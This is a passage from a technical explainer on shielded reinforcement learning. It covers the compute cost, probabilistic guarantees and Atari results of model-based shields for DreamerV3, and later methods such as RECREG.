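(|S|² / α²) · ln(2|A||S| / δ)

times, where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and α is the error allowed per step. In a grid world where each move can lead to only four cells, Goodall and Belardinelli note that 4 can replace |S|. With four actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 0.1, the agent would have to try each action about 10 million times in every state. Their entire Atari run lasted 10 million steps. The formula describes the worst case, and a model may become accurate much sooner, but the theorem cannot confirm that it has.

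For games in which the agent sees only the picture, they prove that errors in predicting the next latent state limit the errors in predicting the game's hidden state. DreamerV3 is trained to reduce the first error, which should also reduce the second. However, the proof assumes that the latent state captures everything relevant in the past pictures and actions, and it does not show that the error ever falls to 0.003.

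A 10% risk is also large when the agent takes it repeatedly. A run of 10 million steps contains about 333,000 stretches of 30 steps. An agent that took the full 10% risk in each stretch would break the rules in about 33,000 of them, even if every check were correct.

### What the simulations cost

Each check takes 512 × 15 = 7,680 steps of the world model. The simulated futures are independent, so one graphics processor can advance all 512 together and finish in 15 passes. Extending the simulations to 30 steps would double the total to 15,360. An exhaustive search with 18 actions takes about 2 million emulator steps to look five steps ahead, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁸ paths to search when looking 15 steps ahead.

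Sticky actions make an exhaustive five-step search nearly 800 times as long, but they add no simulations here. The world model learns how often the emulator repeats an action, and each simulated future includes one random pattern of repeats. Every check also takes the same amount of work, so games running in parallel do not wait for one long search.

Over 10 million decisions, the shield still needs 150 million passes through the network. Assuming one millisecond per pass, this would take about 42 hours. Goodall and Belardinelli trained with eight games in parallel, and handling all eight in the same pass could reduce the time to about five hours. They write that shielding adds no substantial overhead, but they do not report training times.

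Most of the saving comes from sampling, which would also work in the emulator. Since the emulator is a perfect model, 185 futures would be enough, and simulating 15 steps of each would take 2,775 emulator steps per decision. For 10 million decisions, that is about six days at 50,000 steps per second, or eight hours at a million steps per second, excluding the time to run the agent's network. The world model adds the ability to look ahead where no emulator exists, such as on a robot.

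### Results in five Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli trained DreamerV3 with and without the shield on five games. The agents had to avoid getting hit or overheating the gun in Assault; stepping out of bounds or shooting too early in Double Dunk; crashing in Enduro, a racing game; losing energy or a life in Kung-Fu Master; and getting hit, running out of oxygen or surfacing without a rescued diver in Seaquest. The last column gives the better result of two agents without world models, Rainbow and IQN.

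| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | Violations, DreamerV3 with shield | Change | Fewest violations, Rainbow or IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 24,019 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 188,363 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 108,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 284,909 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 53,516 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, but by very different amounts. In Kung-Fu Master, the agent went from a violation every 1.6 seconds of play to about one a minute. In Enduro, it still had one every five seconds, and both Rainbow and IQN did better without a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli do not know why, but suggest that DreamerV3 may be less suited to this game.

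The best score in a single episode rose from 14,738 to 44,467 in Assault, from 97,000 to 117,200 in Kung-Fu Master, and from 4,860 to 145,550 in Seaquest. It hardly changed in the other two games. Goodall and Belardinelli think scores rose because avoiding violations also helps an agent score in these games, but they warn that this will not always be true.

Each result comes from a single run of 10 million steps. The large difference in Kung-Fu Master is unlikely to be chance, but the smaller ones could be. An earlier study by the same researchers, which used DreamerV2 on two games, gives a sense of how much results can vary. In Assault, the shield lowered violations from 11,726 to 8,579 and raised the best score from 34,753 to 57,504. Even without a shield, DreamerV2 had fewer violations than DreamerV3 had with one, although the safety rule and training length were the same.

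In the earlier study, violations in Seaquest fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. The safety rule was stricter than in the later study. It prohibited the submarine from surfacing with plenty of oxygen left unless it had collected all six divers, even if it already had a diver on board. Surfacing with a diver earns points, so this rule could stop an agent from taking easy rewards.

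The shield gives little protection at the start of training. The cost predictor cannot detect violations until the agent has committed some, and the backup policy starts out as untrained as the task policy. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest training these parts in advance on recorded or expert data, much as Saunders and colleagues did with their Blocker. But someone would have to collect that data and make sure it included examples of danger.

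### Later shields that learn from data

Goodall and Belardinelli next applied their method to continuous control in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024). The robot experiments revealed a new problem. If the shield let some unsafe actions through early in training, the task policy could get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earned a high reward.

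*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the neural world model with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. Gaussian processes work poorly when each observation contains many numbers, so they are a bad fit for Atari images.

Other work has restored strict guarantees by assuming more knowledge. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which Goodall and Belardinelli wrote with Edwin Hamel-De le Court, presents a method that guarantees a chosen level of safety throughout training. The environment must have a finite number of states, and engineers must know the transition probabilities that affect safety. They don't have these probabilities for an Atari game.

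*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns these probabilities from sampled transitions. It uses a model that allows for statistical error in the estimates, rather than a single estimate for each probability, and it guarantees safety with high confidence. Its experiments also show that shields based on single estimates can violate the safety rule. AMBS may have the same problem, because it relies on one learned model and adds the same margin of 0.09 everywhere, however unfamiliar the situation.

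A shield can instead demand a larger margin where it has less data. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, describe each state x and action u by a list of features φ(x, u). They assume that the probability of any outcome is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Their program estimates the weights θ from recorded transitions and calculates a cautious estimate of safety,

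ℓ(x, u) = θ · φ(x, u) − βσ(x, u)

where σ is large if the data contain few similar situations, and β sets the level of confidence. The shield allows the action only if ℓ(x, u) is at least 1 minus the permitted risk. By working backwards from the last step, the program finds a set of states in which the agent can probably stay, much as the elimination algorithm does for a classical shield.

If the program tested this set on the same data it used to find the set, errors in that data could make the set look safer than it is. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore collect fresh data for the final test, and the shield adopts a larger set only if that set passes. Each set that passes has a stated confidence level.

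The method needs an initial safe set, and engineers must choose the features before training. Nobody has such features for Atari games. For continuous states, the program also divides the space into a grid whose number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With only two values for each of an Atari screen's 100,800 numbers, the grid would have 2¹⁰⁰⁸⁰⁰ points.

The most recent Atari results come from *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). Its shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and takes over only if the backup policy might be unable to keep the agent safe after that action. AMBS instead simulates the task policy after the proposed action, so it takes over whenever what the agent would do next looks dangerous.

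Suppose a submarine in Seaquest is 5 steps below the surface and has oxygen for 25 more steps, and the task policy plans to keep hunting. AMBS predicts that the submarine will run out of oxygen within 30 steps, so it makes the submarine surface now. RECREG checks whether the backup policy could still reach the surface after one more step of hunting. It could, so RECREG lets the agent continue. RECREG therefore interferes less than AMBS if the backup policy is good.

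RECREG also limits the total risk over an episode to ε. The shield allows an action at step t only if the risk is below εₜ, and these limits add up to no more than ε. With a total risk of 10% and an episode of 1,000 steps, an equal split gives each step a limit of 0.0001. Even with a perfect model, it takes about 23,000 simulated futures without a violation to confirm with 90% confidence that the risk is below this limit. Designers can choose looser limits, but Goodall and Belardinelli note that doing so loses the formal guarantee.

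RECREG gives every rejected action a value of zero to stop the task policy from repeatedly proposing unsafe actions. The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, so a rejected action can never have a higher value than an allowed one. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, in small environments, the agent learns the best policy the shield permits. RECREG earned more reward than the strict shield from 2025 on each of four small tasks, with both methods given the true transition probabilities. On a miniature Pac-Man with a required safety level of 99%, both methods met the requirement, and RECREG's average return was 0.995, compared with 0.966 for the strict shield.

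The Atari experiments combined RECREG with DreamerV3 and tested it on Seaquest under two separate rules. The first was the rule from the five-game study. The second required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, so the shield had to keep track of time. An automaton for this rule has 31 states, but it did not have to be added to the world model, because the model's memory can learn to count the steps.

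Each experiment used five random seeds, which makes the results more reliable than those of the earlier Atari studies. Under both rules, RECREG scored higher than AMBS, plain DreamerV3 and a version of DreamerV3 with a cost limit, and it kept the rate of violations low. The first rule is a weaker test of the shield than the second, because it largely describes good play and plain DreamerV3 also rarely broke it. Following the second rule does less to help an agent's score.
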